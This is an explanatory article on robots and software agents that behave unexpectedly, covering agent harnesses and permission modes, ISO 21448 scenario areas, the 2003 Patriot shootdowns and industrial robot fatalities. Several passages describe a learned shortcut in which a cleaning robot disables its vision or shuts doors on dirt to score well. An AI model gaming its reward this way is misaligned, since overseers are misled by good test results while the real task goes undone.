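# Unanticipated Behaviour of Autonomous Robots and Software Agents as a Public-Safety Risk

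## Robots, software agents and degrees of autonomy

Autonomous robots and software agents are machines and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person deciding each one. The robots include factory arms, warehouse carriers, surgical robots and driverless cars. A software agent is a program that acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a shell, the window in which a person types commands to a computer. Both sometimes behave in ways that the people responsible for them did not expect in that situation, and some of these events injure people or interrupt essential services. The cases range from the industrial robots of the 1970s to the software agents of 2026. Most of the 2026 agents rely on language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text.

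Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The harm a robot could do to a person nearby depends largely on what determines its next movement.

### How a robot works

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that has "a degree of autonomy" in moving around, handling objects or positioning them. A draft revision (2025) describes autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention".

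A robot runs in a loop. Sensors measure the robot's own state, such as the angle of each joint, and its surroundings, through cameras, laser scanners or touch. A controller, made up of hardware and software, compares the measurements with the task and computes the next movement. Actuators, usually motors but sometimes hydraulic or pneumatic devices, carry out the movement. The movement changes what the sensors measure, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

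A wheeled robot that carries shelves through a warehouse might use a scanner to measure the distance to surrounding objects, software to locate itself on a map, and a planner to choose a path to the packing station. If a person steps into the aisle, the next scan shows a new object, and the planner slows the wheels. An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the scan misses the person, the planner computes a path that would be sensible if the aisle were empty, and the motors follow it accurately.

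Two programs control a robot's motion. The task program contains the instructions for a particular job, and someone at the site usually writes it. The control program determines what the robot can do and how it responds, and only the manufacturer can modify it after installation. An operator can therefore know the task program thoroughly and still see a movement that nobody at the site programmed. ISO's entry on singularities gives an example. The speed of a robot's tool, *v*, depends on the speeds of its joints, *q̇*, through a matrix called the Jacobian: *v = J·q̇*. To move the tool at a steady speed, the controller has to solve this equation for the joint speeds. In certain positions, such as when an arm is fully straight, the matrix loses rank and solving the equation would require infinite joint speeds. Close to such a position, a joint may turn very fast even though the task program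 specifies only a slow, straight tool movement. ISO notes that these speeds "can be unexpected to an operator".

### Fixed programs, learned perception and foundation models

The oldest way of controlling a robot is a fixed program. A technician guides the arm through a series of positions, or enters them on a handheld control, and the arm repeats them. Anyone who knows the program can easily predict the arm's behaviour, but the program uses little information about the arm's surroundings. A welding arm of this kind makes the same movement whether the space in front of it holds a car door or a maintenance worker, unless someone has added a sensor and a rule for stopping.

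In learned perception, a neural network handles the sensing half of the loop. Engineers train it on many labelled images until it can turn a new camera image into a list of objects, each with a position and a confidence score. Ordinary code then acts on the list, for example by stopping the robot if a person is within two metres. Nobody wrote the rule that leads from pixels to "person", so nobody can read it to find gaps. Engineers have to test the network on samples instead, and the samples may leave out, say, a worker carrying a sheet of cardboard that hides most of the body. The network may give that worker a low confidence score, and the code then fails to stop the robot even though its stopping rule is correct.

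A foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, can take over much of a robot's planning. It receives camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the damaged boxes by the door", and produces a sequence of steps or even motor commands. All About Industries' *Five IFR trends*, a trade-press account of the robotics federation's outlook for 2026, describes a move away from purely rule-based logic towards robots that learn tasks, partly from simulated data, and take instructions in natural language. This is an industry body's view of the trend and does not show how many robots in use already work this way.

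Safety depends heavily on whether an engineer can list the robot's possible movements beforehand. This is possible, at least in principle, if the robot runs a fixed program. A robot with learned perception may still have a short list of responses, but nobody can say exactly which scenes will trigger which response. A robot that plans with a foundation model can put together a sequence of movements that no engineer has considered. Robots often combine these methods. For example, a foundation model may select the next step while a conventional controller moves the arm and a separate circuit cuts the power if a gate opens.

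### How a software agent works

A language model by itself produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program called a harness, which gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of the tools. The harness checks that the request is permitted, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and the process repeats.

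*How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix a failing software test, the agent might run the tests, read the error message, search for the relevant files, edit one and run the tests again. Each result determines the next step, and an agent can take dozens of steps in this way. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. Unless someone supplies an outside check, the model therefore judges its own work.

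In a terminal, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, subject to its permissions. The harness copies each file before the agent edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but it keeps no such copy for changes to a remote database or to software that has already gone live. The model can also read only a limited amount of text at one time. When that limit is reached, the harness replaces the older text with a summary, and Anthropic warns that "instructions from early in the conversation can get lost". An instruction such as "do not touch the customer records", typed in the morning, may be gone by the afternoon. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a separate file.

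Physics limits how far and how fast a robot's mistakes can spread, whereas a software agent's mistakes can reach any system it has a password for, as quickly as the network allows.

### Partial and full autonomy

Engineers have tried for decades to put degrees of autonomy on a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to the researchers Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. The best-known scale today, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is for cars. This voluntary standard from an association of engineers sorts driving features by which parts of driving a person still does.

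| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback if the system cannot continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Any |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person who must respond to a request | Limited |
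| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Any that a typical skilled driver could manage |

At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over when the car signals for it, and must also respond to an obvious fault such as a broken suspension. From Level 4 upwards nobody has to respond. If the system can no longer drive safely, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, often a stop at the roadside.

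A level describes how the designers have divided the work between driver and system, and people may not do their part. SAE International points out that a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 feature is running still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use at that moment, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. A high level does not imply great skill. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades, because their surroundings are so simple. Judging a feature therefore requires knowing both its level and its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed it. SAE International advises against the term "autonomous", although newspapers, courts and companies still use it.

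Most software agents fit a three-step scale. An agent may ask before each step, ask only at checkpoints, or work alone and report at the end. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every move, while an observer can only watch. They treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended is more autonomous than a powerful agent that has many tools but must consult its user before every action.

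Claude Code offers all three steps, and the user can switch between them mid-job. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode, in which the agent stops before most edits, commands and network connections, and a plan mode, in which it explores and proposes but waits for approval before editing. At the most autonomous step, an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes to read in the morning. Vorwerck recounts this in *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published. Another engineer in the same article returns to checking each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

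Claude Code's default setting has shifted towards more autonomy. In August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans stopped asking users for approval before each action (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Under the old setting, users had been approving 97% of requests. Auto mode is hard to place on any scale that counts human decisions, because most actions are still checked, but by another program.

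Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people used agents before the change, when asking was the default. It analysed just under a million tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figures cover only Anthropic's models, one of which classified the calls. Among Claude Code users, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Stepping in when something looks wrong works only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to catch.

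### Hazard, harm and risk

The warehouse robot can illustrate basic safety terms. Suppose it weighs 500 kilograms with its load and has an arm on top for picking up boxes. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and this robot has several: the moving mass, the arm and a battery that can catch fire. Harm is the injury or damage itself, such as a crushed foot. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

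A hazard can stay the same while the risk changes. The robot is just as heavy in a locked, empty hall at night, but there is nobody there for it to hit. A fence lowers the likelihood of a collision, while a lower speed mainly reduces the severity. Slowing the loaded robot from two metres per second to one cuts its kinetic energy from 1,000 joules to 250, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Risk also depends on the size of the fleet. If a certain accident happens once in a million hours of operation, a company with 500 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year should expect about two such accidents a year.

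Software also has hazards, such as a password to a live database. The risk it poses depends on which agent can use it, what that agent is doing and whether the data is backed up.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys a system and sets its task and permissions, in this case the warehouse company. Others define the word more narrowly; for ISO, an operator is the person who starts, monitors and stops the robot. The worker who takes boxes from the robot is a user. A lorry driver who loses a toe under its wheels while crossing the loading bay is a third party, someone harmed by a system who neither operates nor uses it. With software, one person is often both operator and user, such as a programmer who sets up an agent on a laptop and then works with it.

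### When a failure concerns the public

If a programmer's agent deletes the programmer's own holiday photographs, the loss is private. A failure becomes a matter of public safety when it affects people who did not accept the risk or interrupts a service that many people depend on.

Acceptance of the risk is partly a matter of degree. The warehouse worker knows about the robot, has been trained and is paid to work beside it, though few workers have a say in which machines their employer buys. The lorry driver may have seen a warning sign. A pedestrian who crosses the road in front of a driverless taxi has not agreed to the risk and does not benefit from the ride. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, points out that the people who benefit from AI may not be the people it harms. One of its examples is a data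 centre that makes an office elsewhere more productive while worsening a shortage of drinking water for the data centre's neighbours. It adds that the usual safety frameworks do not settle whose outcome should count for more. This question will come up more often as robots leave the factory. Sales of professional service robots, which include machines for cleaning, inspection and transport, rose by 24% according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*, and many of these machines work where the public walks.

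Interrupted services can harm people far from the failure. Power, water, transport, finance and communications are critical infrastructure, the systems on which health, safety and economic life depend. Coldicutt and colleagues describe such systems as highly interconnected, so that a failure in one can cascade into others. A warehouse can also be part of this chain, though less obviously. If it supplies medicines to a region's hospitals and a faulty update stops all its robots, a patient forty kilometres away goes without a drug, even though the lorry driver in the loading bay is safe.

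## What counts as unanticipated behaviour

Behaviour is unanticipated only in relation to a person and a standard. The person may be a designer, an operator or a bystander. When a warehouse robot runs over a lorry driver's toe, its movement surprises the driver but may not surprise the engineer who chose its route. The standard may be the specification, which is the written account of what the system should do. It may also be the designers' intention, whether or not they wrote it down, what the operator has permitted, or the ordinary expectation of someone who has not read the manual.

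What a machine's designer intends often differs from what its user expects. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on designing safe machines, discusses a machine that starts up in the normal course of an automatic cycle. The start does not count as unintended, but it can still be unexpected "from the point of view of the operator". ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards in cars that arise although nothing has broken, similarly notes that the behaviour a developer specifies may not match what the driver expects.

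*Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2009) repeats a story about a technical meeting where a humanoid robot in the corner suddenly began to move rapidly. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it and did not realise that the robot was already running it. The robot followed its software, but its movement surprised the people in the room, and the researcher had not meant to cause it.

Behaviour counts as unanticipated if the people responsible for a system did not expect it in the situation where it occurred. Their expectations matter most because they choose the system's safeguards. Bystanders' expectations also matter, because people who do not expect a machine to move may stand in its way. Designers have to allow for this even when they know exactly what the machine will do.

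### Kinds of cause

A malfunction is a departure from the system's specification, such as a broken sensor or a coding error. ISO uses the word more broadly in its machinery standard, to mean any failure to perform an intended function.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness that leaves a system unable to handle a situation safely even though nothing is broken. The specification may be incomplete, for example because nobody included an unusual road sign, or the system's abilities may be too limited, as when a sensor cannot see far enough. The weakness has no effect until some circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it. In an example from ISO, a car on a motorway brakes because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO concedes that one could call such a weakness a systematic fault, but keeps it separate because it needs different countermeasures.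 Engineers find malfunctions by comparing the system with its specification, but such comparisons may never reveal an insufficiency.

Emergent behaviour comes from the interaction of several parts or systems, each of which may work correctly by itself. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), a paper on autonomous weapons from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes interactions that form feedback loops, which operators cannot observe directly and have to infer. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could work.

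A learned shortcut is a way of scoring well in training without doing what the designers wanted. In an example UNIDIR takes from the AI researchers Amodei, Olah and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. A shortcut can also rely on an irrelevant clue. In a story that UNIDIR calls possibly apocryphal, a network trained to recognise tanks in photographs learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. ISO would class a shortcut in a car's software as a functional insufficiency. Shortcuts deserve a separate name because the system's test results can look excellent.

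An outside attack is an attempt to make a system act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Human error is a slip, a false belief or a bad decision by someone who designs, sets up, uses or encounters the system.

Some definitions do not separate these causes. The US Defense Department's definition of failure, which UNIDIR adopts, covers human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This breadth is useful for counting all failures, but it does not help an engineer decide whether to replace a sensor or rewrite a rule.

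### A robot shuts a fire door

Suppose a robot cleans an office building in the evenings. Magnets hold the fire doors open, and the robot can release a door to clean behind it or because it has detected smoke. At nine o'clock it shuts a door on the third floor. The door hits a courier walking through and breaks her wrist. A security camera records the accident, and the recording would look the same in every version below.

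| Why the robot shut the door | Kind of cause | Did it follow its specification? | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corroded contact made its sensor report smoke | Malfunction | No | A new sensor, or a second one to confirm the reading |
| There was smoke, and its rule is to shut doors when there is smoke | Perhaps a gap in the specification | Yes | A warning sound, or a check that the doorway is empty |
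| In training, shutting doors on dirty corridors had raised its cleanliness score | Learned shortcut | Yes, but not the designers' intention | A different way of scoring, and retraining |
| A visitor asked it to | Depends on the visitor and on who may give instructions | Depends on the same things | Limits on whose instructions it accepts |
| An intruder with a stolen password sent the command | Outside attack | Yes | A new password and better access control |

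When the rule is correct, the classification depends on what the designers considered. If they thought about people in doorways and decided that a slow, padded door was safe enough, the event surprised only the courier. If they never thought about it, their specification had a gap. If steam from a kettle had triggered the sensor instead, the cause may be a functional insufficiency, because a sensor can meet every figure on its data sheet and still be unable to tell steam from smoke.

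The visitor's request could fall under three headings. If the operator lets anyone instruct the robot and the visitor did not see the courier, the request is a human error of a kind the designers could easily have predicted. If only staff may instruct the robot and its voice recognition mistook the visitor for an employee, the problem is a functional insufficiency. If the visitor wanted to hurt the courier, the request is an attack, even though the visitor did not break into anything and the robot's log would contain the same words as if the visitor had meant no harm.

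The learned shortcut shows that a robot can do something nobody wanted while staying within its permitted scope, since the operator had allowed it to shut doors. Emergent behaviour could arise if a delivery robot that opens any door in its way were added to the same building. Each robot would be following a reasonable rule, but together they would open and shut the same door all evening.

Ladkin discusses a robot that pours hot coffee on someone's head. It may have mistaken the head's position for the cup's, or its program may direct it to pour there. Someone may also have loaded two incompatible pieces of software or a faulty prototype, or malicious code may have got in. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs more than the robot's visible behaviour: the sensor readings, the software version, a record of who sent which commands and, for a learned system, the way its designers scored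 it.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

Finding a cause after an accident is easier than finding it beforehand. ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a driving system might encounter by whether its developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of scenes and events, such as a lorry pulling out while low sun dazzles the camera.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
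|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The fire door can illustrate all four areas, although the standard covers only road vehicles. An empty doorway in a smoky corridor belongs to area 1. Smoke with a courier in the doorway belonged to area 3 until the accident, if nobody had thought of it. After the accident it belongs to area 2, and adding a sensor that holds the door until she is through would move it to area 1. A party balloon drifting past the robot's camera belongs to area 4 because it is harmless and nobody had considered it.

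Developers would rather discover such scenarios without anyone being injured. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how to search for them in simulation. A program lays out obstacles for a simulated vehicle, and if the vehicle breaks a safety limit, engineers record the layout as known and hazardous and start working on a remedy.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in a billion hours add up to one event per million hours. A single scenario that occurs once in ten thousand hours is a hundred times as frequent and, if the harm is equally severe, carries a hundred times the risk.

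Carmakers must evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that they must also show, by statistical testing, that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low, and keep monitoring once the cars are on sale. This is difficult because unknown scenarios cannot be counted. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a research review, notes that the standard provides no way to measure the set of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk.

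"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. People who work beside a machine may have known about a scenario for years.

### Misuse that a designer should expect

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. Investigators believe he was pulling a piece of torn plastic wrapping off the forks without first putting the vehicle into emergency stop, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the path of the sensor. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed work and lowered its forks. Plastic strips often obstructed the vehicles' sensors, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, so it was predictable that workers would keep clearing them.

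ISO's machinery standard defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A designer must take it into account from the start, when setting the limits of the machine. The definition applies whether or not the user is to blame. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a comment from a German commission on workplace safety standards, describes it as the expected use, in addition to the intended one.

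ISO 21448 divides misuse by its effect. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway feature in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse leaves the system's behaviour unchanged but makes the result worse. For example, a driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 car cannot correct its steering error.

The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), a draft of the same standard, gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for a real one. Yet this behaviour is also quite predictable, so the exclusion seems to be based on who should be responsible for the result. It does not make a pedestrian in front of that car any safer.

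### The guided vehicle of 2019

On 24 May 2019 a worker in the United States was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless carrier that follows set routes. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the account of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Someone had changed the vehicle's software to mark a previously excluded area as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there, pinning her between two pallets. A colleague tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

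The vehicle followed its new settings, so its route was not a malfunction, and by the standard of permission it was in the right place. The main cause appears to be human error, either in changing the settings or in doing so while someone was working there. It is unclear who made the change and whether anyone had told the woman working there. The failed emergency stop looks like a malfunction, though the short account does not rule out that the colleague could not press the button properly. There may also have been a functional insufficiency, since a vehicle that sets down heavy pallets near people could have a sensor to check that the space is empty. A single label such as "software error" would leave out at least two of these possibilities.

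She reasonably expected the vehicle to stay out of that area, because it had done so before. The change made her experience misleading, and she may have had no way to tell from the vehicle's appearance that anything was different.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and shoots down missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

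The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs how a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado met the classification criteria because they were very broad, covering missiles of this type from all over the world. A transponder fault, probably in the power supply, prevented the Tornado from answering the encrypted electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, and the crew did not know about the fault. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers had little information about other air traffic. They had been trained to react quickly and trust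 the system, and with about a minute to decide, they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The battery was working without a full link to its headquarters, which is what the Ministry means by operating autonomously. People launched the missile, relying on a machine's classification.

Most of the categories apply at once. The transponder fault was a malfunction, though in the aircraft rather than the weapon. The broad criteria were a functional insufficiency, and the missing codes and poor planning of air routes were human and organisational failings. The combination was emergent, since the Ministry's board of inquiry concluded that a working transponder alone would have prevented the attack. No outside attacker was involved. By the standard of permission, the weapon's crew did nothing irregular. *Probe Says Tornado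 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile. Agreement among three groups is reassuring only if they have independent information.

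The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. All nine engagements probably succeeded, however, and none of the missiles did any damage. Stricter criteria or a slower response would have protected the Tornado, but might have weakened the defence against a faster or better-equipped enemy.

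### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

After an accident of this kind, someone usually argues that nobody could have prevented it because nobody could have foreseen it. The loss of the Tornado required a combination of an undetected transponder fault, broad criteria, missing codes, a weak radio link and a descent at the wrong moment. On this view, nobody could have guarded against that combination because nobody had imagined it. The Ministry of Defence itself spoke of "unique circumstances" (FlightGlobal, 2004), although it also listed a series of avoidable weaknesses.

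The argument has some force, because twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, too many for designers to study one by one. UNIDIR draws on Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, which concerns systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that what happens in one part affects the next without any slack. Perrow argues that small failures in such systems combine in ways that operators do not understand in time, and that serious accidents are inevitable. Even a backup can contribute, because it adds parts that may interact. According to high reliability theory, good organisation and constant attention to possible failures can prevent accidents. Its supporters cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as examples. UNIDIR leans towards Perrow. It warns that debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on the "responsibility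 gap", the question of who answers for a machine's decisions, and has neglected accidents.

Someone who accepts normal accidents theory expects accidents without knowing which ones will happen, and so cannot claim to be completely surprised when one does. Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Anyone could have predicted that a door that shuts by itself might hit someone, even though nobody could have predicted that it would break a particular courier's wrist at nine o'clock on a particular evening.

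People did foresee the Patriot shootdowns, if the behaviour is described broadly. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, and the Defense Science Board called this "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had revealed the same weakness. UPI (2003) reported that the F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. This is weaker evidence, since White may already have known about the Tornado shootdown.

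A mistake was also likely because Patriot units had so many possible encounters with friendly aircraft, which the board estimated in the millions. If each of *N* encounters independently has a probability *p* of ending in a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For illustration, two million encounters with an error rate of one in a million would give a chance of about 86%.

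A defender of the original argument can reply that any failure is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, but a description as broad as "something will go wrong" helps nobody. A description is useful if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution without relying on details that came to light only afterwards. "A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder may look like a missile" meets both conditions. It suggests checking every transponder by radio after take-off, as the commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended. This check works whatever caused the fault. For the guided vehicle, the description would be "people may still be working in an area about to be opened to the vehicle", and the precaution is to clear the area first.

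Applying the test can lead to different answers for a failure's cause and its effects. A British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust in both engines just before landing at Heathrow in 2008. In 2009 the most likely cause was a previously unknown form of icing in the fuel system, and Ladkin observes that the failure surprised both pilots and designers. The designers could hardly have built a fuel system to resist an unknown kind of ice, but they could have asked what pilots would need if both engines lost power close to the ground, whatever the cause.

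Learned shortcuts fall somewhere between these cases. The designers of the cleaning robot may never have thought of fire doors as a way to hide dirt. But by 2016 researchers had described robots that hide messes, which was enough to suggest measuring cleanliness with sensors that the robot cannot cover, switch off or shut behind a door.

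## How robots injure people

Most serious accidents with factory robots happen when a person comes within the robot's reach to repair, clean or adjust something, and the robot makes the next movement in its program. This can happen even when all the equipment is working properly. On 29 March 2018 a 63-year-old worker in the United States entered a robotic cell, the guarded space in which robots work, to adjust a sensor. According to OSHA's account, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker asked the operator to restart the equipment, watched three robots complete two cycles, and stepped into the area of one of them during the third. The arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. The account mentions no fault in the robot, which had apparently made the same movement twice while the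 worker watched.

A robot that is waiting for a signal can look switched off, and repairing it may supply the signal. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a case in which a robotic platform struck and killed a worker after someone accidentally tripped a light sensor. In another, a moulding machine started its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. The worker who died under a driverless forklift in 2015 had probably just pulled away the plastic that was keeping it still.

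### The first deaths in the United States

In 1979 a robot arm that fetched parts at an American car factory struck and killed a worker. The arm kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a death from 1984 in much more detail. It reports an investigation by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. A 34-year-old in Michigan operated a robot that took metal castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press, a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. He had 15 years' experience of die casting and had recently taken the manufacturer's week-long course on the robot. On 21 July he entered its working area while it was running, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot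 swung round and pinned him against a steel pole, a safety device meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague went to look only after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes, and rescuers had to fetch a control unit from another robot to free him. He died five days later.

The first documented robot-related death in the United States was in 1979. The victim was Robert Williams, who worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, and a jury awarded his family $10 million in 1983. Layne, who worked for NIOSH, also dates the first death to 1979, but relies on a 2019 summary by the International Federation of Robotics, which would be thin evidence by itself for an event 40 years earlier. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) calls the 1984 Michigan death the first documented one in the country, and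 Sanderson and colleagues call it the first publicly documented one. CDC limited its statement to "information available to NIOSH", which learned of the 1984 death through voluntary reports by medical examiners and coroners. It was the first robot-related death that NIOSH investigated.

The safety rail at the Michigan plant left gaps of 32 and 19 inches (81 and 48 centimetres) beside the machines, and co-workers had seen the operator inside before. His entry was reasonably foreseeable misuse, as ISO's later machinery standard defines it. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that his own behaviour may have been the main cause, because his training had warned him to stay out, but this puts too much weight on the warning. The investigators' recommendations included a complete fence, no more safety poles, and paint on the floor to show the robot's full range of movement. The company replaced the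 rail with a fence.

In four earlier deaths in Japan, as in Michigan, robots pushed or crushed experienced workers against other equipment. One man had climbed over a safety fence and another over a conveyor. A third restarted a robot before he was clear of it, and the fourth was still inside the work area when a colleague started a welding robot.

### What the injury figures show

Three studies cover a broader range of accidents. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. The census draws on death certificates, government investigations and news reports. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analyses the reports that employers must send to OSHA when an accident at work puts someone in hospital or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye.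 *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses South Korean accidents collected from government statistics and investigation reports.

| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and period | United States, 1992–2017 | United States, 2015–2022 | South Korea, 2009–2019 |
| Total | 41 deaths | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 369 accidents |
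| Type of robot | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | 54 stationary, 23 mobile | Industrial robots |
| Main kinds of harm | In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power hit the worker | Stationary robots: finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots: fractures of the legs and feet | 191 people caught or crushed, 134 collisions; hands and fingers injured most often |
| What the worker was doing | Maintenance in at least 24 cases | Often maintenance or adjustment, or walking into a mobile robot's path | Normal operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% |

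The Korean figure for normal operation is easy to misread, because typical accidents in that group resemble the maintenance accidents. They happened while workers were checking products, dealing with an emergency or removing debris without properly stopping the robot.

Layne's total is probably too low, because the search would have missed reports that called the machine a "manipulator". Maintenance appears in 42% of the accounts from the first half of the period and 73% from the second, but the later accounts were also more detailed. Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations in factories worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, although worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots around American workers.

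The reports that Sanders and colleagues used leave out minor injuries, and many give little detail about how the accident happened. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the main causes found in the 77 accidents, including guards that workers could easily bypass, failures to isolate the power during maintenance, and collision sensors that could not detect a limb on its own.

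Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous place. They trace this behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines, and criticise companies for leaving such pressures out of their risk assessments. Three assessments they examined, all from large electronics manufacturers, listed 70 hazards between them, none of which concerned psychology or job stress. Their classification depends heavily on judgement, however. If a worker reaches past a missing guard, one investigator may record unsafe behaviour and another an unsafe condition. The yearly figures also need some caution, because they name 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents although their data begin in 2009.

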